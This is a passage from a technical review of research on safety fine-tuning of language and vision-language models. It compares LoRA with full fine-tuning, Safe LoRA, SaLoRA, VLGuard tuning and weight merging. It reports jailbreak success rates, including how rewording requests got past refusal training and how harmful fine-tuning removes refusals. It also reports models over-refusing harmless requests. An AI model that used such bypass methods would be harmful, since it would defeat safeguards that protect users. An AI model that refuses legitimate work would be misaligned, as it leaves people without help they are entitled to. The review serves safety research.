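| Mistral 7B, full | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B, LoRA | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 6.20 |

LoRA improved safety slightly less than full fine-tuning did, but preserved far more of the models' abilities. Adding 12,000 general instructions to the full fine-tuning data narrowed the gap in abilities but did not close it. With those instructions, the fully fine-tuned Qwen model scored 61.4 per cent on MATH-500 and its attack success rate rose to 16.25 per cent, both worse than the LoRA model's results.

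The fully fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models scored below 10 per cent on MMLU, far worse than guessing. An answer counts as correct only if it starts with the right option, so a refusal counts as an error. Mou and colleagues read some answers and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. Much of the drop in scores therefore probably came from over-refusal rather than forgetting, though the study did not measure over-refusal separately.

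Training also went further than necessary in the full fine-tuning runs, since attacks almost never succeeded by the end. A shorter run or a lower learning rate might have given a better balance between safety and ability. Mou and colleagues do not plot safety against ability over the course of training, so their results do not show whether full fine-tuning matched LoRA's balance at an earlier point.

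The pattern was similar with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. LoRA left all three models easier to attack than full fine-tuning did on the same safety data. For Mistral, the attack success rate was 40.00 per cent with LoRA and 0.05 per cent with full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning also reduced its MMLU score to 0.16 per cent.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested models after every pass through the training data, up to 5 passes for full fine-tuning and 10 for LoRA. They used three DeepSeek-R1 models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before answering. The safety examples paired harmful requests with a one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal.

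Full fine-tuning made the models safer but lowered their scores in mathematics, science and coding. LoRA made them about as safe on plain harmful requests and mostly kept their scores close to the original, even at rank 1. The fully fine-tuned models often refused coding questions, so over-refusal again explains some of the difference in scores.

Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, but with rank 1 and an α of 16, LoRA's first update to a typical weight is about a seventh the size of full fine-tuning's. Update size also differs between LoRA ranks. If α stays at 16, the first update is proportional to 16/√r, so a rank-16 adapter's is a quarter the size of a rank-1 adapter's. Rank 1 was enough to teach these refusals, but its advantage over higher ranks may come partly from its larger updates.

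LoRA's advantage disappeared when Xue and Mirzasoleiman added refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They conclude that LoRA works especially well for reasoning models. But Mou and colleagues found a large advantage in ordinary chat models, so it isn't limited to reasoning models. Model size, the safety data or the choice of ability tests could explain why the results differ.

### Why LoRA might forget less

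Mou and colleagues propose that LoRA avoids the directions that matter most to the original model. They split the original matrix W₀ and the change ΔW into components by singular value decomposition:

W = USVᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions the matrix responds to, and S gives the strength of each response. The team calculated the dot products between the eight strongest input directions of ΔW and those of W₀. A value near 0 means two directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are the same. The highest values were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

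LoRA's low values may come from its random initialization. The input directions of its weight change, BA, all come from A, which starts as random numbers. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with typical dot products of about 0.016, and the largest across all of a model's matrices would be about 0.06. LoRA's directions were therefore not much closer to the model's main directions than random ones would be.

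Mou and colleagues infer that LoRA's weight change does not interfere with the model's original abilities. Their mathematical argument requires the input directions of the change to be perpendicular to those of the original weight matrix, W₀, but they compared only the eight strongest. If W₀ has full rank, its input directions span the whole space, so no nonzero change can be perpendicular to all of them.

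LoRA also changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it changed the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change.

If refusals depend on W₀'s main directions, this account implies that LoRA should damage refusals less than full fine-tuning does. The Alpaca experiments by Li and colleagues offer an indirect test, because PiSSA is designed to train those directions. PiSSA had a higher rate of unsafe answers than LoRA for all four models at both ranks, which is consistent with this account. But PiSSA starts with two non-zero matrices, so the same learning rate probably produces larger changes than in LoRA, which could explain the result just as well.

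Xue and Mirzasoleiman give a different explanation, based on a simplified model in which each task is a single matrix. Training starts at Θ_old, the matrix for the old ability, and the new task requires Θ_new. Full fine-tuning ends at Θ_new and loses the old ability completely. LoRA can change the matrix along only r directions, and ends at

W = Θ_new⁽q⁾ + (Θ_old − Θ_old⁽r−q⁾)

where M⁽q⁾ keeps only the q strongest components of a matrix M. LoRA spends q of its r directions on learning the new task. The remaining r − q erase the strongest parts of the old ability, because the new task's data contain some noise along those directions and responding to it increases the error.

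The damage depends on how many directions the old ability uses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measure this by the intrinsic dimension, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. If r is at least as large as the number of directions the new task needs, r_new, the share of the old ability that LoRA loses is at most about

(r − r_new) / intrinsic dimension of the old ability

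If the new task needs one direction and the adapter has rank 16, 15 directions are spare. These could remove at most about 13 per cent of an old ability with an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, but up to 97 per cent of one with a dimension of 15.5. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning has a high dimension and refusal a low one, so LoRA can add refusals without damaging reasoning.

Their argument is less reassuring when the old ability is refusing and the new task is answering questions about images. If refusals depend on only a few directions, a rank-128 adapter has enough spare capacity to erase them. But under this argument full fine-tuning erases everything, so LoRA can do no more damage. So neither Mou's account nor this one predicts the LLaVA result, in which LoRA lost more safety than full fine-tuning.

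The simplified model also conflicts with Zong and colleagues' explanation that LoRA learns more from a small number of samples. In the simplified model, an adapter with too few directions for the whole task learns the strongest components first. These components should represent patterns that many training samples share, not the content of 247 harmful samples among 665,000. The two ideas are compatible only if the harmful samples strengthen something the model also learns from the other data, such as a general tendency to comply.

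All these predictions assume a linear model trained until it stops improving. LLaVA-1.5 was trained for one pass over its data, and full fine-tuning probably did not come close to erasing Vicuna's abilities. The theory shows how restricting rank can affect a model by itself, but it cannot establish what happened in two training runs of 5,200 updates.

### Correcting the adapter with Safe LoRA and SaLoRA

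*Safe LoRA* is mainly about a method of the same name, which tries to remove the harmful part of an adapter after training. It needs no safety examples, only the weights of the chat model and of the base model from which its developers made it. For each adapted matrix, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's: V = W_chat − W_base. This difference is called the alignment matrix.
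2. Calculate C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the adapter's change ΔW by C. This strengthens the output directions that chat training changed most, relative to the others.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
5. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, keep ΔW.

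Hsu and colleagues assume that V represents safety, although it contains everything that chat training changed, including conversational style. When they replaced the base model with a chat model that had lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning, the results were almost the same.

For Llama-2-Chat fine-tuned on the mixture of summaries and harmful examples, a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices for correction. After the correction, the attack success rate fell from 45.45 to 8.79 per cent, while the score for summaries hardly changed, from 50.66 to 49.79 per cent.

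The results for purely harmful data are less informative. Correcting every adapted matrix produced a model with a harm score of 1.055 and an attack success rate of 3.03 per cent, almost the same as the original Llama-2-Chat. Deleting the adapter would have given nearly the same result. C can shrink ΔW as well as change its direction, so a useful control for the mixture would be to delete the adapter from the seven matrices and compare the results.

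Hsu and colleagues present C as a fast approximation to the standard projection matrix

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The adapted matrices in Llama-2-Chat are square. If V is square and has full rank, this formula simplifies to the identity matrix, which leaves ΔW unchanged. Yet the paper reports that the exact version lowered the harm score from 4.66 to 1.18, so either V did not have full rank or rounding errors affected the inversion. The explanation that the method projects an adapter into a "safety subspace" is therefore doubtful, even if multiplying by C works in practice.

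SaLoRA restricts the adapter during training instead. Li and colleagues ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and found the 32 strongest directions in each adapted layer's output. If the columns of U are these directions, the adapter's contribution for an input x becomes

(I − UUᵀ)BAx

where I is the identity matrix. The multiplication removes any part of the contribution that lies along the 32 directions, so the adapter can't change the layer's output there. It can still use the thousands of other directions to learn the new task.

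After training on Alpaca, the smaller Llama-2-Chat gave unsafe answers 3.5 per cent of the time with SaLoRA at rank 16 and 4.4 per cent at rank 32. With Safe LoRA, the rates were 15.7 and 14.5 per cent. SaLoRA had an advantage in this test because its safety directions came from the 70 per cent of AdvBench not used for testing. Testing on a different set of plain requests would better show how far the protection extends.

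### Changes in harm during training

Most of these studies test a model once, at the end of training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested their models after each of five passes through the data. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 on five harmless datasets, and gave them 1,840 harmful requests from four collections.

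Llama-Guard-3 generally labelled more answers unsafe after the first and second passes, and fewer after that. By the fifth pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. The 1-billion-parameter Llama became less safe on average, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which started with 27 per cent of its answers unsafe, became safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovered. Qi and colleagues also found that more passes over Alpaca did not necessarily make Llama-2-Chat more harmful, and suggest that overfitting also makes a model worse at giving harmful answers.

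This matters for LLaVA because its second stage makes only one pass through the data. If harm rises and then falls, a comparison after one pass can make a method look safer because it has moved more slowly or has already passed the peak. LoRA and full fine-tuning could follow the same curve at different speeds and so have different attack success rates when training stops. Testing saved versions of both models throughout training would show whether this happened.

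The measurements are unreliable for some datasets. Models trained on ARC (multiple-choice science questions) or BoolQ (true-or-false questions) sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. When a user asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder, one model replied "FALSE", and Llama-Guard-3 labelled the answer unsafe. After LoRA training on ARC, 48.74 per cent of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen's answers were labelled unsafe, but many of these were probably meaningless rather than harmful.

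The same error can make a safety method look better than it is. Safe LoRA reduced that rate to 5.75 per cent, but it also made the answers more coherent, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the judge proper sentences to assess. On other data, Safe LoRA's results were mixed. It lowered the share of unsafe answers from 6.93 to 3.18 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on school mathematics, and hardly affected accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen trained on science questions, it raised the share from 5.71 to 9.74 per cent and lowered accuracy by almost 2 points. These figures compare the most accurate version of each.

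LLaVA-1.5's many short-answer samples may have also taught it to give very short answers, and both a phrase list and Llama-Guard can count a one-word reply as a successful attack. The two judges' agreement that LoRA was worse on text could therefore reflect a shared mistake if the LoRA versions gave more of these answers. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether this happened.

The choice of requests and judge can also reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the original on SorryBench but less safe on harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The smallest Llama's share of harmful answers sometimes fell while it complied with a larger share of requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity to detect incoherent answers. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model.

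### Learning rate, batch size and a fair comparison

The three studies that trained models on the same safety-related data both ways used quite different settings.

| Study | Models | Data | Learning rate, full | Learning rate, LoRA | LoRA rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat 7B | 100 harmful examples | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 8 | Equal loss of safety |
| Mou and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral | about 4,000 refusals | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | mainly 8 | LoRA gained less safety and kept more ability |
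| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Three DeepSeek-R1 models | refusals | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1 | Similar safety, more reasoning ability kept with LoRA |

In Qi and colleagues' runs on Alpaca, raising the learning rate alone roughly doubled the share of answers with the top harm score. Smaller batches (fewer samples per update) also generally did more damage. They suggest that larger and less stable updates push the model further from its safety training. Smaller batches also mean more updates in each pass through the data.

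The same learning rate affects some models more than others. Hsu and colleagues needed a rate of 0.001 to remove Llama 3's refusals with 100 harmful examples, 20 times the rate that was enough for Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on Alpaca at a learning rate suitable for ordinary use raised attack success by only about 3 points. Higher rates weakened its refusals more but also made it much less useful. A developer who tests only one learning rate could therefore conclude that a model is robust or a method is dangerous when the result is due to the learning rate.

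Mou and colleagues chose a different learning rate for each method after finding that high rates caused severe forgetting in full fine-tuning and low rates made LoRA learn slowly. This is reasonable for practical use, but it leaves open whether the method or the rate caused the difference in results. As with LLaVA, giving both methods the same rate does not solve this problem, and a fair test needs several learning rates and random seeds for each method, and models that perform equally well on the training task.

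The other conditions are easier to match. Both methods should start from the same model and receive the same samples in the same order, with equal batch sizes. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used four samples per processor step for LoRA and eight for full fine-tuning on their two smaller models, and they trained LoRA for twice as many passes over the data. Unless they combined several steps into one update, LoRA made up to four times as many updates. The test should use one prompt format, report over-refusal and coherence, and include requests that some models answer and others refuse.

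Hsu and colleagues' mixture of 100 harmful examples and 1,000 summaries would work well for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. After LoRA training, the model answered fewer than half of the harmful requests, so the rate for full fine-tuning could be clearly higher or lower. Varying the number of harmful examples from 0 to 100, while matching the two methods' scores on the summaries, would directly test whether LoRA learns more than full fine-tuning from a small share of harmful examples.

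## Restoring refusals with image-text safety data

Developers can restore a vision-language model's refusals by training it further on examples of safe behaviour. For LLaVA-1.5, this takes less than an hour and removes nearly all harmful answers on several standard tests. The results are also relevant to two other questions: whether LoRA matters once the data contain refusals, and whether image-text training erases the old refusals or only suppresses them. But later studies found that the tuned models reject many harmless requests and sometimes respond more to a question's wording than to its meaning.

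### VLGuard and its two uses

Zong and colleagues took the 2,000 training images in their safety dataset, VLGuard, from five existing collections, which include hateful memes, misleading advertisements and pictures of weapons. They used GPT-4 with vision to label each image as harmful or safe and to write the accompanying text. Each of the 977 harmful images has one instruction and a refusal that explains the problem. Each of the 1,023 safe images has both a harmless question with an ordinary answer and a harmful request with a refusal. This gives 3,023 instruction-response pairs, about two thirds of which are refusals.

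In mixed training, a developer adds the VLGuard safety pairs to LLaVA's 665,000 samples and repeats stage 2. Post-hoc tuning trains the finished model for three passes over VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary samples from LLaVA's data. This takes fewer than 200 updates, compared with about 5,200 in stage 2.

The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered, according to the phrase list.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench with suffix | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe | FigStep |
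|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.50 | 74.00 | none |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 | 91.20 | 90.40 |
| Post-hoc, full | 0.00 | 13.08 | 6.00 | 80.80 | 0.00 |
| Post-hoc, LoRA | 0.19 | 12.31 | 5.00 | 77.20 | 0.00 |
| Mixed, full | 0.19 | 10.58 | 4.00 | 82.40 | 0.00 |
| Mixed, LoRA | 0.19 | 11.15 | 4.00 | 83.60 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.50 | 75.20 | none |
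| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.00 | 85.20 | 92.90 |
| Post-hoc, full | 0.19 | 6.15 | 2.00 | 77.20 | 0.00 |
| Post-hoc, LoRA | 0.38 | 9.81 | 5.50 | 83.20 | 0.00 |
| Mixed, full | 0.00 | 8.46 | 0.50 | 84.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixed, LoRA | 0.00 | 11.15 | 0.10 | 83.60 | 0.00 |

(The 0.10 in the last row must be a misprint, because one answer out of 200 is 0.5 per cent.)

VLGuard also reduced the attack success rate against MiniGPT-v2 on plain AdvBench, from 19.04 per cent to 3.00 with post-hoc tuning and to zero with mixed training. Three evaluators compared small samples of answers from before and after tuning, without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the tuned LLaVA models' answers to harmful requests at least 90 per cent of the time, but showed no consistent preference between answers to harmless ones.

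### LoRA and full fine-tuning after safety tuning

At 7 billion parameters, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave almost equal results after post-hoc tuning, with the LoRA model answering 64 of the 520 suffix attacks and the fully fine-tuned model answering 68. Before post-hoc tuning, the LoRA version of LLaVA had answered 21 more attacks than the fully fine-tuned version.

At 13 billion parameters, LoRA was still slightly worse than full fine-tuning on the suffix attack, with 51 answers compared with 32 after post-hoc tuning (z ≈ 2.2) and 58 compared with 44 after mixed training (z ≈ 1.5). Llama-Guard's labels don't show a consistent gap. It labelled 9.00 per cent of answers unsafe for post-hoc LoRA and 7.50 per cent for post-hoc full fine-tuning, but 0.96 and 7.50 per cent for the mixed models. It also labelled 10 per cent of the smaller mixed LoRA model's answers to plain AdvBench unsafe, which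 is hard to believe because the phrase list found a refusal in all but one of the model's answers.

Adding safety data made both kinds of model about equally safe, which is good news for a developer who lacks the resources for full fine-tuning. The results are weaker evidence about LoRA itself, because the zeros on FigStep leave no room for a difference and the learning rates differed even more than in LLaVA's original training. For post-hoc tuning, Zong and colleagues used 0.0002 with LoRA and 0.00001 with full fine-tuning. The results also don't show which method loses more refusals when the data contain few of them.

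In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the original LLaVA models, without safety tuning, on VLGuard's harmful test images. They used a vision-language model to exclude irrelevant answers from the successful attacks. At 7 billion parameters, attacks succeeded 64.25 per cent of the time with full fine-tuning and 64.72 per cent with LoRA. At 13 billion, the rates were 68.10 and 67.87 per cent. With 442 test images, these gaps are one or two answers. As with FigStep, LoRA's disadvantage on harmful text did not extend to this image test.

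### Which parts of the data matter

Zong and colleagues varied the data for post-hoc tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of requests the model answered. "Safe image" means VLGuard test questions that pair a harmful written request with a harmless picture.

| Tuning data | AdvBench with suffix | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe | Safe image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
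| None | 78.27 | 26.50 | 91.20 | 87.46 | 90.40 |
| VLGuard alone | – | 0.00 | 41.60 | 0.54 | – |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA samples | 13.08 | 6.00 | 80.80 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 Alpaca samples | – | 8.50 | 81.10 | 1.20 | – |
| Text-only safety data and 5,000 LLaVA samples | 8.90 | – | – | 85.13 | 87.00 |

Zong and colleagues say that they used LoRA here, but the safety figures for the standard mixture match their fully fine-tuned model.

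Training on VLGuard alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts, even though a third of VLGuard consists of ordinary answers. Adding 5,000 everyday samples prevented most of this over-refusal, and text-only samples from Alpaca worked as well as LLaVA's image data.

Text-only safety data restored refusals on the text tests but hardly changed the results with images. The tuned model still answered 85 per cent of harmful written requests paired with a harmless picture, even though the harmful words were in the text, as in AdvBench. It seems to have learned to refuse only when no image was present. This fits the finding that an image moves a request's activations away from the region where text refusals work.

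Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, found that text-only safety training can sometimes help more. With Llama-Guard-3 as judge, training on a different text-only safety set cut the FigStep rate of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 50.00 to 3.60 per cent, but cut that of InternVL2.5, a newer model, only from 38.80 to 30.60 per cent. How far text refusals carry over to images therefore depends on the model, the data or the judge.

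Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 samples. A small number was enough for plain harmful requests, while larger amounts increased resistance to the suffix. In another run, after tuning on 500 samples with no privacy examples, the model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test. It had either learned a general idea of harm or begun refusing unusual images in general, and a test with harmless but unusual images would help distinguish these explanations.

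### Erased or suppressed refusals

The quick recovery suggests that LLaVA still had most of what it needed to refuse, as does the nearly unchanged ability of LLaVA and Vicuna to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. But speed alone is weak evidence, because a model that had never learned to refuse might learn to just as fast from 2,000 clear examples. Tuning such a model on the same data would provide a baseline.

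Tuning on VLGuard also made the models more resistant to suffix attacks than Vicuna. Vicuna answered 69 per cent of these attacks and the tuned 7-billion-parameter models answered 11 to 13 per cent, so this resistance must be largely new. The discrimination measure d′ on XSTest rose from 1.98 in LLaVA to between 2.4 and 2.7, compared with 1.95 in Vicuna. The tuning did not restore exam knowledge, as the smaller mixed model scored 37.74 per cent on MMLU, about the same as LLaVA and 11 points below Vicuna.

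Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, tested the idea of suppression more directly. They first used LoRA to tune four LLaVA models on versions of VLGuard with one part changed at a time. Replacing the images with random harmless ones, or every detailed refusal with a single sentence, made almost no difference. The one clear exception was a model built on Llama 3, which answered 38.4 per cent of FigStep prompts after the images were replaced.

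They then removed all the harmful content. They took 2,000 medical conversations about images from the LLaVA-Med dataset, replaced one answer in each with a standard refusal, and added 5,000 ordinary LLaVA samples. The table shows the results as percentages, scored using a phrase list.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench, answered | FigStep, answered | XSTest, safe answered | XSTest, unsafe refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
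| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 96.37 | 100.00 | 92.00 | 75.50 |
| With medical refusals | 5.60 | 0.20 | 90.40 | 82.00 |
| With VLGuard | 0.18 | 0.00 | 77.20 | 96.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 97.80 | 99.80 | 90.00 | 84.50 |
| With medical refusals | 1.79 | 0.00 | 90.40 | 90.50 |
| With VLGuard | 0.36 | 0.00 | 77.60 | 97.00 |

Refusals made up 28.6 per cent of this training data. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that could not recognise harm should have refused about that share of all requests. The trained model instead refused almost all of the harmful image requests and few ordinary ones. They conclude that safety alignment is "not lost but rather obscured" by training in which the model always complies.

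Another explanation is that the models learned to refuse images unlike those in LLaVA's data, since all the answered examples came from that data and all the refused ones came from a different source. FigStep's typeset lists also look nothing like ordinary photographs. On MMInstruct, a set of harmless image questions from another source, the smaller model's compliance fell from 100 to 88.4 per cent, while its compliance on LLaVA's data hardly changed. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain part of the effect, but the model still answered most of the MMInstruct questions, so it wasn't refusing everything new. Harmless questions typeset in FigStep's format would be a better control.

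The medical refusals also improved refusal of unsafe text prompts much less than VLGuard did. With them, the smaller model refused 82.0 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 75.5 per cent before and 96.5 per cent with VLGuard. If the image training had only suppressed the old text refusals, one would expect a larger recovery.

Harmful examples matter most when refusals are rare. Wang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's second stage with the medical refusals mixed in, using full fine-tuning. With about 13,000 refusals, equal to 2 per cent of the original data, the model still answered 58.93 per cent of MM-SafetyBench and 99.40 per cent of FigStep. Zong and colleagues' mixed training used only about 2,000 refusals, yet it reduced the FigStep rate to zero. Whether safety training needs harmful data, the question in Wang and colleagues' title, therefore seems to depend on the training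 recipe. A short post-hoc run can teach refusal on image tests without harmful content, but in mixed training the model needs examples of what to refuse.

Yang and colleagues tuned models on neutral questions about threatening images, without using any refusals. Their results depended on which model wrote the image descriptions and answers. GPT-4o-mini produced a stronger safety effect than GPT-5 and two other more capable models, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its short, concrete descriptions. This also suggests that safety tuning can work through features other than explicit lessons about harm.

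Removing a harmful behavior may be harder than restoring refusals. After Gulati and Raval retrained their biased Gemma 3 on safe examples, the misalignment score for its answer to one ordinary photograph fell from 95 to 55, but the answer still contained stereotypes.

### Mixed and sequential tuning of Llama-2-Chat

Lee and colleagues tested VLGuard on models built from Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, with harder text attacks. They either mixed VLGuard into the image-text training or tuned the model on it afterward. The table gives results as percentages, and the scores for text and image attacks are averages over several tests, with Llama-Guard-3 as judge. The last two rows for each backbone show results for further tuning after image-text training.

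| Model | Text attacks | Image attacks | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Accuracy on vision tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 10.4 | none | 68.0 | none |
| After image-text training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Mixed with VLGuard | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Merged weights | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 61.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.6 | none | 27.3 | none |
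| After image-text training | 58.7 | 97.3 | 25.3 | 61.1 |
| Mixed with VLGuard | 51.1 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 60.9 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 1.0 | 1.1 | 92.8 | 39.9 |
| Merged weights | 0.8 | 1.1 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

Mixed training nearly eliminated unsafe answers on the image tests, on average, but left most of the text attacks working. The model built on Llama-2-Chat still gave unsafe answers to 48.6 per cent of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. On SorryBench, where the requests are plainer, the rate fell from 26.2 to 15.8 per cent. Zong and colleagues saw much lower rates after mixed training, partly because they tested on AdvBench, where the requests are openly harmful. Despite the low image average, the model still failed 39.5 per cent of the time on SIUO, an image test where harm arises from the combination of text and picture.

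Tuning on VLGuard afterwards stopped almost every attack but caused severe over-refusal. For Llama-2-Chat, this looks like a return to the original chat model's behaviour, since that model refused 68.0 per cent of the safe prompts. That can't be the general explanation, because Vicuna refused 27.3 per cent and the tuned model built on it refused 92.8 per cent.

A more likely cause is the lack of other training data. Lee and colleagues describe this stage as tuning on VLGuard and do not mention the 5,000 ordinary samples that Zong and colleagues found essential. Their sequential results therefore show the effect of leaving those samples out and are poor evidence against the full post-hoc recipe.

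Llama-2-Chat's vision accuracy fell from 64.3 to 42.3 per cent, but nearly all of the fall comes from MME, a set of two-choice questions, where the score dropped from 61.2 to 2.01. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the tuned model must have refused or replied in a form that the exact-match scoring rejected. It lost only 5.2 and 2.8 points on the other two vision tests.

Lee and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation on a model built from Tulu 2, a relative of Llama-2-Chat trained without reinforcement learning. Training on preferences about text alone lowered the success rate of text attacks from 64.7 to 40.9 per cent, but that of image attacks only from 95.4 to 90.8 per cent. This agrees with Zong and colleagues' finding that safety training on text carries over poorly to images. Training on preferences about both images and text lowered the success rate to 19.5 per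 cent for text attacks and 14.0 per cent for image attacks, but the share of safe XSTest prompts the model refused rose from 14.4 to 42.0 per cent.

### Weight merging

Lee and colleagues propose merging two models to avoid the choice between safety and usefulness. They started from their Llama-2-Chat model after image-text training. One copy became the safe model by training on VLGuard, and another became a better conversationalist by training on WildVision-Chat, a set of chats about images. They then averaged each pair of corresponding weights:

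θ_merged = α θ_safe + (1 − α) θ_chat

An α of 0.4 gave the best overall score. Because both copies started from the same weights θ₀, this is the same as

θ_merged = θ₀ + 0.4 (θ_safe − θ₀) + 0.6 (θ_chat − θ₀)

The merged model contains 40 per cent of the change from safety tuning and 60 per cent of the change from chat training. Its attack success rates stayed below 1 per cent, and its accuracy on the vision tests recovered to 61.6 per cent. Two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE, did slightly worse.

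A developer could test whether merging needs the chat model at all by adding 40 per cent of the safety change to θ₀ and nothing else. If this worked as well as merging, the full safety run had changed the model too much, and fewer passes or more ordinary data might give the same balance. Lee and colleagues also chose α using the same safety and vision tests on which they report success, so the result may look better than it would on new tests.

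The comparison of merged Llama models does not include over-refusal rates, although over-refusal is the main problem that merging should solve. The Vicuna version is encouraging because it refused 31.1 per cent of safe prompts instead of 92.8 per cent. But its accuracy on the vision tests was only 49.4 per cent, nearly 12 points lower than before safety tuning.

### Refusals tied to wording

A tuned model can do well on a safety test by learning which questions look like the refused examples. Chen and colleagues found that some common words in VLGuard appear mainly in refused questions and others mainly in answered ones, even though these words have little to do with whether a request is harmful.

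To test whether the models relied on particular wording, researchers rephrased VLGuard's test questions while keeping their meaning. They tested eight tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, covering both sizes, both fine-tuning methods and both ways of using VLGuard. Rephrasing raised the attack success rate from at most 1.6 per cent to between 42 and 69 per cent. Similar changes to harmless questions raised the refusal rate from under 5 per cent to between 76 and 95 per cent.

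The attack figures count a request as successful if any of three rewordings worked, which raises them. With a single rewording, the rates for the 7-billion-parameter models were 21 to 40 per cent, still far above the original results. The tuned models also over-refused without any rewording, rejecting 57 to 69 per cent of harmless questions from SPA-VL, another safety dataset, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the original LLaVA models.

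Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning made no consistent difference to this weakness. After mixed training at 7 billion parameters, rewording succeeded against 69 per cent of requests with LoRA and 55 per cent with full fine-tuning. After post-hoc tuning at 13 billion, it succeeded against 42 per cent with LoRA and 69 per cent with full fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues propose unlearning as an alternative to teaching refusals. It changes the model so that it no longer gives useful answers to unsafe requests. With their best method, attack success stayed at 9 to 11 per cent when prompts were reworded, and the model still answered most harmless questions. However, 94 per cent of the smaller fully fine-tuned model's responses to harmful requests were irrelevant, and only 5 per cent were refusals. Irrelevant responses prevent harm but can confuse users, and a check that only looks for refusal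 phrases would count most of them as successful attacks.

### Judging the whole situation

Ding and colleagues tested VLGuard on newer models and on MSSBench, where the same harmless-sounding request is safe with one image and dangerous with another. A model has to answer normally in the first case and give a warning or refusal in the second. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged correct. The d′ values are calculated from these percentages as for XSTest.

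| Model | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 99.23 | 4.98 | 0.78 |
| With VLGuard | 64.37 | 62.07 | 0.68 |
| With rewritten answers | 91.19 | 22.99 | 0.61 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 99.67 | 3.00 | 0.84 |
| With VLGuard | 63.33 | 60.33 | 0.60 |
| With rewritten answers | 88.33 | 35.44 | 0.82 |

Fine-tuning on VLGuard made both models warn or refuse far more often, but it did not raise d′, which measures how well they tell the situations apart. The tuned Qwen2-VL also seems to have become more likely to refuse when any image was present. When Ding and colleagues replaced the picture with a plain white image, it refused 42.15 per cent of the safe instructions, compared with 32.57 per cent with the relevant picture and 17.62 per cent with text alone.

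The tuning also worsened performance on ordinary vision tasks. On a test with several images per question, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 62.90 to 45.79 per cent, and many of the failed answers began with an apology. InternVL2.5 lost only about 2 points. Ding and colleagues describe the VLGuard data as one third harmless, which matches VLGuard with no ordinary samples added. If they added none, these results have the same weakness as Lee and colleagues' sequential runs.

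In the rows marked "with rewritten answers", a larger model replaced VLGuard's refusals with short explanations of why the request is unsafe, followed by a safe response. These answers restored Qwen2-VL's score on the multi-image test to 61.75 per cent and kept the FigStep rate at 0.20. They also reduced over-refusal, but the d′ values show no clear gain in judgement. Ding and colleagues argue that a model has to practise reasoning about how text and images combine, and they built a dataset of 4,000 examples to train this.

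### Audits from 2026

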